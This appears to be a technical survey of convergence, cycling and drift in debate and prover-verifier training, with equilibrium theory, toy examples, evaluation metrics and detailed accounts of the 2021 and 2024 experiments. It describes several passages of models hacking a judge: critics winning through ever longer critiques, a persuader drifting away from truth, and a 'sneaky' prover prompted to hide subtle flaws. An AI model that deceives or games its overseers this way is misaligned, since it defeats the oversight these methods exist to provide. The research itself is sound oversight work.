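# Evidence of convergence, cycling and drift in debate and prover-verifier training runs, 2021 to 2026

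## What convergence, cycling and drift look like in adversarial training

Debate and prover-verifier games train AI models against each other so that a weaker judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Both are forms of scalable oversight, which is research on supervising models whose work the supervisor cannot check directly. A model trained on a weak supervisor's approval can learn to win approval without being right. Both methods are meant to prevent this by adding a model with a competing goal.

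*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the debate game. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may be a person or a model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player trains to raise its own chance of winning. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. In a common variant, one model, the proposer, gives an answer and another, the critic, argues against it. The judge's weights usually stay frozen while the debaters train.

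*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the other method, the prover-verifier game. A strong prover sends a message about a problem, and a weaker verifier reads it and answers. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier says "yes", even if "yes" is wrong. Some versions use two provers, a helpful one that tries to convince the verifier of correct solutions and a sneaky one that tries to convince it of incorrect ones. Unlike the usual debate judge, the verifier also trains, on problems whose answers the trainers already know. The game is not zero-sum, because prover and verifier both earn reward when the verifier correctly says "yes".

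The theory of both games is mostly about equilibrium, the point at which neither player can do better by changing alone. Irving and colleagues argue that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, they hope that in every equilibrium both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also show that, with optimal play, a judge capable only of fast computation could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that can be solved with modest memory but may take an enormous amount of time. The proof compares finished strategies, showing that the honest side has a good reply to everything the other side might say. It does not model how players learn or how they behave when partly trained. In their one experiment, the judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters chose their pixels by searching the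 tree of possible moves, without any learning.

Irving and colleagues treated whether training would find an equilibrium as a separate question, and hoped that it would. Eight years later, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) complain in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the theory has still largely ignored that debate is a training protocol. Players may be unable to find a winning strategy even if one exists. Their paper gives cases in which opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a constant number of mistakes. For prover-verifier training, Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

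### Equilibrium, and the distance from it

Let $p$ be the strategy of one player (the prover or proposer) and $v$ the strategy of the other (the verifier or critic). A strategy here is a whole policy, everything a model would say in reply to every question and every opposing statement. Two debaters can therefore vary their arguments from one debate to the next and still have converged. Write $u(p,v)$ for the first player's average payoff. In a zero-sum game the second player receives $-u(p,v)$, and a pair $(p^*,v^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium when

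$$u(p,v^*) \le u(p^*,v^*) \le u(p^*,v) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and } v.$$

The left half means that no other $p$ would do better against $v^*$. The right half means the same for the second player, who wants $u$ to be small.

A Stackelberg equilibrium adds an order of play. In the verifier-leading version the verifier commits to a rule first, taking into account how the prover will respond to it. With $L_p$ and $L_v$ for the losses that the prover and verifier minimise,

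$$v^* = \arg\min_v L_v\big(p^*(v),\,v\big), \qquad p^*(v) = \arg\min_p L_p(p,v).$$

The order of moves matters because a Nash equilibrium can be useless. Suppose the verifier ignores every message. The prover then gains nothing by sending informative messages, and the verifier gains nothing by reading uninformative ones. Neither can improve alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A verifier that moves first can avoid this outcome. Anil and colleagues prove that, if the verifier chooses its rule before seeing the problem, the verifier-first equilibria are exactly the reliable checking procedures.

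Some debate protocols also have only a Stackelberg guarantee, meaning that each dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the reply may depend on that strategy in a complicated way. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) offer a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. They assert that training towards such equilibria is much more stable in practice. This is plausible, since a player's dominant strategy stays the same when the opponent changes, but they make the claim in a theoretical paper and did not measure it.

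Players who have not reached equilibrium can be near it or far from it. The usual measure of the distance is exploitability:

$$\text{exploitability}(p,v) = \max_{p'} u(p',v) - \min_{v'} u(p,v').$$

The first term is the payoff the best possible $p'$ would earn against the current $v$, and the second is the payoff the current $p$ would earn against the best possible $v'$. The gap between them is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still describes exploitability as the standard measure for approximate equilibria. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides the gap by the number of players, which halves it here. In a prover-verifier game, where the payoffs do not sum to zero, the natural replacement is the sum of what each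 player could gain by changing alone.

Convergence means that further training no longer changes either player's strategy in any way that matters to the game. Training can fail to converge even in very small games.

### Two small games that do not settle

In the first game one player picks a number $x$ and wants the product $f(x,y)=xy$ to be large, and the other picks $y$ and wants it to be small. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. Suppose both players learn by gradient steps of size 0.1, each reacting to the other's last number:

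$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1\,x_t.$$

From (1, 0) the players move to (1, −0.1), then to (0.99, −0.2), and continue around the origin. Each step turns the point by about 5.7 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so a full turn takes about 63 steps. After 100 steps the players' distance from the equilibrium at the origin has grown from 1 to about 1.64, even though both followed their own incentives at every step. If the rules limit both numbers to the range from −2 to 2, exploitability equals $2(|x|+|y|)$ and rises from 2 to about 4.5 over the same 100 steps.

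*ApproxED* (2023) attributes the trouble to relearning: each time $x$ changes sign, the second player's best reply flips, and it has to learn a good answer again. The outward movement has a different cause, which Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras explain in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019). In continuous time the players would travel along a circle, but a step of finite length follows the tangent and lands outside it. When the players take turns, each responding to the other's newest number, the outward movement stops and they circle at a nearly constant distance, here between about 0.98 and 1.03, without converging. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that circling also occurs in games of this type where players don't choose a number directly, but control their strategies only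 through a nonlinear function of their parameters, as a neural network does.

Averaging the players' positions over time can hide this movement. Over the 100 simultaneous steps, their average position is only about 0.26 from the origin, while their final position is 1.64 away. Many convergence theorems are about this average. Lechner and colleagues point out that the existing efficient learning methods for debate bring time-averaged play to equilibrium. A developer who deploys the last checkpoint, the model saved at the end of training, does not get this guarantee.

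The failure is harder to see in rock-paper-scissors. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and each new checkpoint is the best response to the one before. If checkpoint 1 always plays rock, checkpoint 2 plays paper, checkpoint 3 plays scissors and checkpoint 4 plays rock again. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (2025) gives this cycle of period three as its example of self-play failing to converge. The table shows the row checkpoint's win rate against the column checkpoint, counting a tie as half a win.

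| | 1 (rock) | 2 (paper) | 3 (scissors) | 4 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rock) | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 (paper) | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 (scissors) | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 (rock) | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Self-play, shown on the diagonal, stays at 50%. Exploitability stays at 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest value this game allows, because there is always a reply that beats the current checkpoint in every game. At equilibrium, where the three moves are played at random with equal probability, self-play also gives 50%, but exploitability is 0. Every checkpoint beats its predecessor in 100% of games, so a log of wins against the previous version would look like unbroken progress. Exact best responses are an extreme case, but *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that gradient descent with large steps also cycles through the moves of such games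 in a fixed order.

### Four ways a run can go

Ideally, the players settle on honest play, in which the proposer gives correct answers, the critic points out real flaws, and neither would win more by playing differently.

The players can also settle on play that hacks the judge, winning verdicts by exploiting its errors. Such play can be an equilibrium because the payoff depends on the verdict, not the truth. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw early signs of this in preliminary runs. With no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. They regard judge hacking as the probable default unless the trainers restrict the players. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also cites theoretical work in which a judge's systematic errors let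 dishonest debaters win. Even infrequent errors can cause many mistakes. In the setting of Lechner and colleagues, for any constant $d$ above 1, there are problems on which a learner with a perfect judge makes at most $d$ mistakes, but $k$ corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $dk$. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can fall to the rate of wrong labels.

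Cycling means that the players keep returning to strategies they had abandoned, with each strategy beating the one before it but no overall progress. Irving and colleagues describe how this could happen in debate. While learning to be honest, both players also learn to expose lies. Once there are no more lies to expose, they forget how to do it, and one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. A possible remedy is to train against a pool of opponents from earlier in the run, as the first version of the Go program AlphaGo did, though Irving and colleagues note that a pool is neither guaranteed to work nor always necessary.

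Drift is sustained movement in one direction away from the goal, as when a model becomes more persuasive but not more truthful. It can occur without an opponent. When Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to convince a frozen judge, its reward rose, but its answers became less accurate and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth.

These outcomes are hard to tell apart from a short record of training. Drift may lead to a stable strategy that exploits the judge, and the first quarter of a cycle looks just like drift. In the game $xy$, for example, anyone who stopped after 15 steps would have seen only a steady fall in $y$.

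Evidence that a training run has converged does not show that it has converged on honesty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument a developer might make before using a debate-trained system. It separates the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium from the claim that the system is rarely wrong in any such equilibrium. The equilibrium may also be only local, meaning that no small change would help either player, although a large one would. The sketch offers diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look roughly reasonable as evidence that training has converged, but notes significant uncertainty about whether gradient descent can reach the intended equilibrium in realistic time.

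### What each measurement can distinguish

The self-play win rate is the cheapest measurement and the easiest to misread. Where both sides play the same role with the same weights, it is 50% by symmetry and carries no information at all. Where the roles differ, as with a proposer and a critic, its level reflects the balance between them, but a flat line still has several explanations. Suppose each player has a single skill number, $a$ for the proposer and $b$ for the critic, and the proposer wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-(a-b)})$. Only the difference matters. If $a-b$ stays at about 0.4, the proposer wins 60% of debates, and the curve is flat in all of these cases:

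- Both players are at equilibrium, and neither number moves.
- Both players improve at the same rate, say by 3 units over the run.
- The proposer learns very slowly, gaining 0.02 units over the run. Its win rate rises by half a percentage point, which a test of 1,000 debates, with a margin of error of about 3 points, will not pick up.

Rock-paper-scissors adds a fourth explanation, a cycle.

Cross-play, in which checkpoints from different points in training play each other, can distinguish some of these cases. With matched improvement, the final proposer would beat the first critic about 97% of the time, compared with about 60% in the other two cases. Kenton and colleagues ran matches between checkpoints because both players may be changing even when the win rate is stable. A steady rise in one player's results against a fixed opponent indicates learning, and a pattern of wins that keeps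 reversing indicates a cycle. But cross-play cannot distinguish equilibrium from learning too slow to detect, and its results depend on which checkpoints the researchers saved. With only checkpoints 1 and 2 of the rock-paper-scissors run, paper looks like a simple improvement on rock. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) argue more generally in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that an agent that appears dominated may belong to a cycle that the observer has only partly seen. If the researchers saved only every third checkpoint, all of them would play rock and tie, and the run would appear to have converged.

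Researchers often summarise such a tournament with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo gives each player one number $r$ and predicts that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $1/(1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400})$. This assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) observes that rock, paper and scissors receive equal ratings, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock, although paper always wins. The paper also gives a real example from Go, in which one version of AlphaGo beat a second in 70% of games, the second beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Ratings also depend on which players enter. A player's rating rises with every extra copy of an opponent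 it beats, and a training run that saves many near-identical checkpoints adds such copies.

Debate results can be transitive. In a tournament of 11 language models, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) found only one marginal violation across 55 pairings. But those were separate models of very different strength. Successive checkpoints of one model are a harder test of transitivity because they differ less in overall skill, so skill gaps are less likely to mask a cycle. Even where a single rating scale fits, a rising rating means only that later checkpoints win more verdicts.

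Researchers need to measure both parties' accuracy against ground truth. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, and judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth. Researchers can use these numbers together with the reward to detect judge hacking and drift. Each number is misleading alone. For example, if the proposer is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is 90% accurate. Anil and colleagues warn that a verifier's accuracy during training is a poor metric even when it is high, because the verifier may be relying on an accidental feature of the current prover's messages that goes with wrong answers, rather than checking the argument. A new prover without that feature would then fool it. Stable accuracy also doesn't prove that the players have settled, since they may be cycling among strategies that happen to be equally accurate. The larger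 difficulty is that measuring accuracy requires known answers, which are missing in the tasks for which people want debate.

The closest practical approximation to measuring exploitability is the fresh-attacker test, which freezes one player and trains a new opponent against it. Timbers and colleagues explain that this is feasible because the frozen player makes the environment fixed, so the opponent can be trained with standard reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues propose the test for verifiers, either by training the prover further or by optimising its messages directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests training one debater further while holding the other constant.

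The test can uncover weaknesses that self-play misses. KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far above human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs because it had learned little besides how to lure KataGo into one kind of blunder. Cross-play would not have included this adversary, since it covers only opponents that the run itself produced.

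A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one because the attacker may not have been good enough, so the gain it achieves is only a lower bound on exploitability. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a very simple poker strategy that always calls, their trained attacker found just 69% of the available gain. Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A chess player who loses to one brilliant line is as exploitable, in the strict sense, as one who always resigns, so Timbers and colleagues recommend also reporting how much training the attacker needed. In debate, a new critic that beats a frozen proposer may have found a real error in the proposer's answers, or it may have found a way to make the judge reject correct ones. Both count as exploitability, and researchers can tell them apart only by checking the answers against the truth.

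Repeating a run with different random seeds shows whether the observed behaviour is typical or an accident of one run. Agreement between seeds does not show that any run reached equilibrium, since they may all drift or cycle in the same way. Averaging over seeds can also make cycling runs look as if they have reached equilibrium. Suppose three rock-paper-scissors runs cycle through the moves in the same order and at the same rate, but start from rock, paper and scissors respectively. At every step the three runs play three different moves, so their average is the one-third mix, which has zero exploitability, although each run is as exploitable as the game allows. Plotting each seed separately would show the cycle.

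## The 2021 prover-verifier experiments with small networks

Anil and colleagues ran the first prover-verifier training in 2021, on two toy problems. They used small networks trained from scratch, not language models. On the first problem, the prover had two hidden layers of 100 units, the verifier had one, and a laptop was enough to train both. The small scale allowed Anil and colleagues to work out what the equilibria look like, prove that gradient descent reaches a good one in a simplified case, and compare the proof with an actual run.

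### Who commits first

Given the prover's message $z$ and whatever part of the input $x$ it can process, the verifier assigns a probability $p_v$ to each possible answer. The two losses have the same form:

$$L_v = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(y \mid x,z)\big], \qquad L_p = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(y' \mid x,z)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $y'$ is the answer the prover defends. In a yes-or-no problem $y'$ is always "yes", so the two losses are identical when "yes" is correct and opposed when "no" is correct.

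The goal in "Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games" is a verifier that is complete and sound. Completeness means that some prover can get it to accept every true case, and soundness means that no prover can get it to accept a false one. Whether an equilibrium has these properties depends on the order of three events: the prover chooses its strategy, the verifier chooses its strategy, and the players see the problem. The players may also choose at the same time, which makes eight possible orderings.

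| Order of events | Is every reliable protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium reliable? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | yes | yes | none |
| Verifier, problem, prover | yes | yes | none |
| Both players together, problem | yes | no | verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
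| Problem, both players together | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier sees the problem before it chooses a strategy. It can then adopt the constant rule that is right for that problem, so it doesn't need to learn to check anything.

The paper uses the name "flood-the-zone" for what happens when the prover commits first, after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true. Suppose that half the cases are true and that the verifier sees only the message. Its best response to a message $z$ is to say "yes" with probability $v(z)$, the share of true cases among the inputs that produce $z$. This probability averages 1/2 however the prover writes its messages. Since $-\log$ is convex,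 the prover's average loss $\mathbb{E}[-\log v(z)]$ is at least $-\log(1/2)$, and equals it only if $v(z)$ is 1/2 for every message. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information. Fully informative messages would be the worst choice, because the verifier would then give "yes" a probability of zero on false cases and the prover's loss would be infinite.

If the verifier commits first, the prover can't influence the rule by being vague, so it sends a valid proof wherever one exists. Any rule that accepts some false claims, or rejects true ones that have proofs, leaves the verifier with a positive loss, so the verifier chooses a complete and sound rule, which brings the loss to zero.

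This argument needs a perfect rule to be available, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows how much depends on that. The theorem assumes a deterministic verifier that never accepts a false claim. Such verifiers can handle only problems in NP, the class in which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Interactive proofs can handle more because they tolerate some chance of error, but once the verifier can make mistakes, a reliable protocol need not be an equilibrium. In the paper's four-input example, a randomised verifier accepts every true case when the prover helps, and accepts false cases at most 5/8 of the time whatever the prover does. This counts as a valid proof system because the two error rates add up to less than 1. It is not an equilibrium, because the prover can change its message on one false input and raise its chance of acceptance there from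 3/8 to 5/8.

### The binary erasure channel

Anil and colleagues studied convergence on a problem they could solve by hand, based on the binary erasure channel, which delivers a bit either intact or as a blank. The prover sees a bit $x$, and its goal is to make the verifier answer 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message and has to guess $x$. The prover can send 0, 1 or one of several blank tokens, but it cannot send 1 when $x=0$ or 0 when $x=1$, so a message of 1 proves that $x=1$. In the ideal protocol, the prover sends 1 whenever $x=1$, and the verifier answers 1 if it receives a 1 and 0 otherwise.

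By their Theorem 4, gradient descent under simultaneous play reaches this protocol from any starting point at which the prover has some chance of sending each permitted message. The proof treats all the blanks as a single token, 2. Let $a$ be the probability that the prover sends 1 when $x=1$, and $b$ the probability that it sends 0 when $x=0$. The proof also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so that it is always at its best response to the current $a$ and $b$. A smoothing term of strength $\lambda$ keeps its probabilities away from 0 and 1. The verifier then accepts tokens 1, 0 and 2 with probabilities

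$$q_1 = \frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}, \qquad q_0 = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda}, \qquad q_2 = \frac{1-a+\lambda(2-a-b)}{(2-a-b)(1+2\lambda)},$$

and the prover's gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L_p}{\partial a} = \log q_2 - \log q_1 < 0, \qquad \frac{\partial L_p}{\partial b} = \log q_2 - \log q_0 > 0.$$

Gradient descent raises $a$ and lowers $b$. On true inputs the prover does better with the proof than with a blank. On false inputs it does better with a blank than with a 0, which would reveal the answer. But as $a$ rises, fewer of the blanks come from true inputs, so the verifier accepts blanks less often. With $\lambda=0.05$, it accepts half of them when $a=b=0.5$, about 14% when $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, and under 5% when $a=1$. At that point a blank is no better for the prover than a 0, so $b$ stops at whatever value it has reached. Different runs may therefore end with different mixtures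 of zeros and blanks on false inputs, but this doesn't affect the game.

Theorem 5 covers the same channel with the prover moving first. The only change in the calculation is that the prover's gradient now includes the verifier's reaction. Write $u = (1-b)/(1-a+\lambda(2-a-b))$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L_p}{\partial a} = -\log(1+u) \ \text{ (simultaneous)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_p}{\partial a} = -\log(1+u) + u \ \text{ (prover first)}.$$

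Because $\log(1+u)$ is smaller than $u$ for every positive $u$, the extra term reverses the sign of the gradient. At $a=b=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the gradient changes from about −0.65 to about +0.26. Then $a$ and $b$ both fall to zero, and the prover sends blanks for every input.

Training converges in both cases, but only the simultaneous game produces a useful protocol. It does so because the prover's gradient doesn't account for how sending proofs on true inputs makes its blanks on false inputs less convincing. A prover that accounted for this effect would play a better strategy for itself and give the verifier no useful information. For the verifier-first orderings, which have the best equilibria, "Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games" shows only local convergence, meaning convergence from starting points already close to the equilibrium.

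Little of this carries over to large models. In the proof, the players adjust the probability of each message directly and follow exact average gradients. A language model's parameters affect all its messages at once, and its trainers estimate gradients from samples. The unforgeable token is a bigger problem, because a language model can write any sentence, true or false. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* and proved their own equilibrium theorem, but they noted that language models can represent only some of the strategies it assumes. They also had no formal guarantee that neural networks would find the equilibrium efficiently.

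### What happened in training

In both experiments, Anil and colleagues updated the players alternately with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. They based their choice of alternating updates on *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the prover-verifier paper. It proves that alternating updates can converge much faster than simultaneous ones. The number of steps grows with $\kappa$ instead of $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ measures how badly conditioned the game is. The proof covers zero-sum games in which each player's own loss is strongly curved, and mostly applies only near the equilibrium. It excludes games like $xy$, which lack that curvature and in which alternating players keep circling. The prover-verifier game is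 not zero-sum and neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem is a reason to try alternating updates but not a guarantee that they will work.

For the channel task, the prover chose from 16 tokens, and each batch held 2,000 random bits. The verifier made five updates for every prover update. Anil and colleagues found that extra verifier updates helped, especially by keeping the verifier from ignoring the prover's messages early in training. This schedule matches the fast verifier in the proof of Theorem 4, but it is the reverse of the usual approach to finding a verifier-first equilibrium. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) have the leader, here the verifier, learn slowly so that the follower can stay close to its best response. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore recommend faster updates for the prover. Anil and colleagues did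 not try to compute the verifier-first equilibrium directly, because the gradients it requires take a lot of computation. Since every verifier-first equilibrium of their game is also a Nash equilibrium, they searched for a Nash equilibrium and planned to check afterwards whether it was one of the good ones.

The verifier soon learned that token 0 means $x=0$. At around iteration 400 it learned the desired protocol, and the authors report that this drove the whole system into the desired equilibrium. They had set training to stop once the verifier, when frozen, reached perfect precision and recall. The run shows that training can reach the protocol, but it is weak evidence about whether further training would have kept it there. There is some reason to expect that it would. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters would forget how to expose lies once nobody was lying, but in this game half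 the inputs are false and the prover argues "yes" on all of them, so the verifier always has false claims to reject.

The second task, FindThePlus, used 10-by-10 images made of red and blue pixels. Every image contained a plus sign three pixels wide, and the prover argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could process only the parts of the image inside four movable windows, and the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, determined where each window pointed. A linear classifier then gave the answer from the contents of the windows.

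The researchers intervened more in this task. Before the game began, they trained the prover for 100 steps to classify the images, which brought it to about 80% accuracy. Pretraining the prover until it stopped improving made the results worse. The prover and verifier each started with one update per turn. Whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 turns, the prover received more updates per turn, up to 15. The researchers reported that such adjustments made learning faster and more consistent but were not essential.

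When the image contained a blue plus, the prover learned to send its location and the verifier learned to accept. Otherwise, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it. The prover still sent these misleading locations at the end of training, as expected at this equilibrium, because doing so did not reduce its payoff.

Training was less steady than on the channel task. According to an appendix, the verifier's performance "tends to fluctuate all throughout training". The paper does not plot the fluctuations, so it is unclear whether they were noise around a stable protocol or a cycle in which the verifier repeatedly lost and relearned part of it. For this task, the paper reports the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four random seeds, so the published result may differ from where a typical run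 ended.

### Attacks on the frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues use "tell" for an accidental cue in the prover's messages that makes a verifier's training accuracy misleading. Suppose a prover sends token 7, one of the blanks, whenever $x=1$, and token 9 whenever $x=0$. A verifier that accepts 7 and rejects 9 is right every time. But a new prover could send 7 when $x=0$ too, and so fool this verifier on every false input.

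The paper therefore reports two fresh-attacker tests. The first froze the verifier and trained the prover against it for another 500 steps, which was enough for the prover to stop improving much. The second started from the prover's message for each input and, instead of training the prover network, adjusted the message directly to raise the verifier's score for "yes". It did this with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients. This attacker can tailor its message to each input, whereas a prover network has to learn one set of weights for all of them. The tests correspond to the two verifier-first orderings, with the prover choosing before it sees the problem in the first test and after it sees the problem in the second.

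For comparison, a second verifier was trained with a collaborative prover, which always argued for the correct answer. The table gives the results as printed. "Game" refers to the verifier trained in the prover-verifier game.

| Task | Attack | Recall, game | Recall, collaborative | Precision, game | Precision, collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | further prover training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
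| Channel | optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | further prover training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.0 |

The word "precision" must be a mistake for "specificity", the share of false cases that the verifier rejects. The paper's captions use "specificity", and the numbers make sense on that reading. Precision is the share of accepted cases that are true, so a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5 when half the cases are true, and it can't have a precision of 0 and a recall of 1. The attackers got the collaboratively trained verifier to accept every false case. The game-trained verifier rejected all of them except about 1 in 100 FindThePlus images when the attacker optimised the messages directly.

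This result comes close to showing that the players had reached an equilibrium on the channel. The channel has only 16 tokens, so an attacker could overlook few options. If the verifier accepts all true cases and no false ones, neither it nor the prover can gain by changing strategy.

The FindThePlus result is less conclusive. The 2021 paper acknowledges that there may be false proofs that the verifier would accept but that are hard to find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial inputs, describes how some defences distort a model's gradients, so that attacks that follow the gradient fail even though harmful inputs are as common as before. FindThePlus may have a similar problem by construction. The gradient shows how the verifier's score would change if a window moved slightly, but not how it would change if the window moved to the other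 side of the image, so L-BFGS can stop at a patch that is only better than its neighbours. The images are small enough to test every window position, at least to the nearest pixel, but the 2021 paper does not report such a test. More recently, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that inconsistent testing of gradient attacks can severely distort estimates of robustness, and introduced a benchmark for comparing the attacks.

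Later work with small networks also depends on the strength of the adversarial prover. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) train a verifier alongside two provers, one helpful and one adversarial. They observe that games played on raw pixels scale poorly to large images, so their provers select from a list of recognisable concepts instead. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the adversarial prover has a certain strength relative to the helpful one, and Turan and colleagues say that this relative strength cannot in general be estimated from data.

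Both tests by Anil and colleagues also examine a single saved verifier. They measure how well it resists attack, but not whether it would stay resistant with further training. This matters for FindThePlus, where performance kept fluctuating and they chose the checkpoint partly by its score on the same attack that they then reported. A developer who took the last checkpoint might have got a weaker verifier. Their theorems describe exact equilibria, and they call for more work on how the players behave in approximate ones. Their caution about deploying a system before it reaches equilibrium applies to their own second experiment, because they did not show that training had settled.

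## OpenAI's 2024 prover-verifier rounds on school mathematics

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the prover-verifier game, which had been tested on small networks in 2021, to language models from the GPT-4 family. They trained the models on grade-school word problems over several rounds. They wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning that a person can quickly check whether they are correct.

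When Kirchner and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model only for correct final answers, it became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. The researchers hoped that solutions simple enough for a weak verifier would also be easier for people to check.

The OpenAI researchers kept the 2021 game's goals of completeness and soundness, but in a weaker form. The verifier had to withstand only sneaky provers from the same model family as the helpful one, after limited optimisation. They asked whether one system can trust another of known size, architecture and training, which is a narrower question than whether any false proof exists that the verifier would accept.

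### One round of training

Each problem had a known numerical answer, so a program could grade every solution by its final line. Kirchner and colleagues enlarged the problem set with ChatGPT and split it in half, so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem. In the main run, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. Both models had been lightly finetuned on mathematical text, including human-written derivations.

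A round had four steps:

1. Both models returned to their initial weights.
2. The researchers assembled solutions for the verifier to study. In round 0 these came from the untrained base prover. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds replaced some of them. Each prover contributed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, each earlier round had the same share, and the total per problem stayed fixed.
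3. The verifier trained on this mixture for a fixed amount of time, learning to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
4. The prover trained against the new verifier with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

If $V(x,z)$ is the verifier's score for solution $z$ to problem $x$, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ are a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the verifier minimised

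$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(V(x,z^+) - V(x,z^-)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,z)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term depends only on differences between scores. The second keeps the scores centred on zero.

The helpful and sneaky provers were one model with two prompts. The sneaky prompt instructed the model to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer and not to point it out. The model played each role half the time, and training included a small penalty for moving far from its initial behaviour. Only the solutions in the verifier's training mixture carried over from one round to the next.

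### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three reward formulas. Let $c=1$ when a solution suits its role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and $c=-1$ when it does not. Let $V'$ be the solution's score minus the average score of the batch sampled for the same problem and role. The signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward is

$$R_{\text{SRC}} = \begin{cases} c\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

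The correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) reward is

$$R_{\text{CGC}} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } c = 1,\\ -2 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where −2 is a constant below practically all the verifier's scores. The third reward is the verifier's score itself, $R = V$, with no roles.

Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions to a problem, with an average score of 0.5. The rewards would be:

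| Solution | Verifier score | SRC | CGC | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2 | −1.5 | −2 | 2 |
| B, incorrect | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C, incorrect | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D, correct | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

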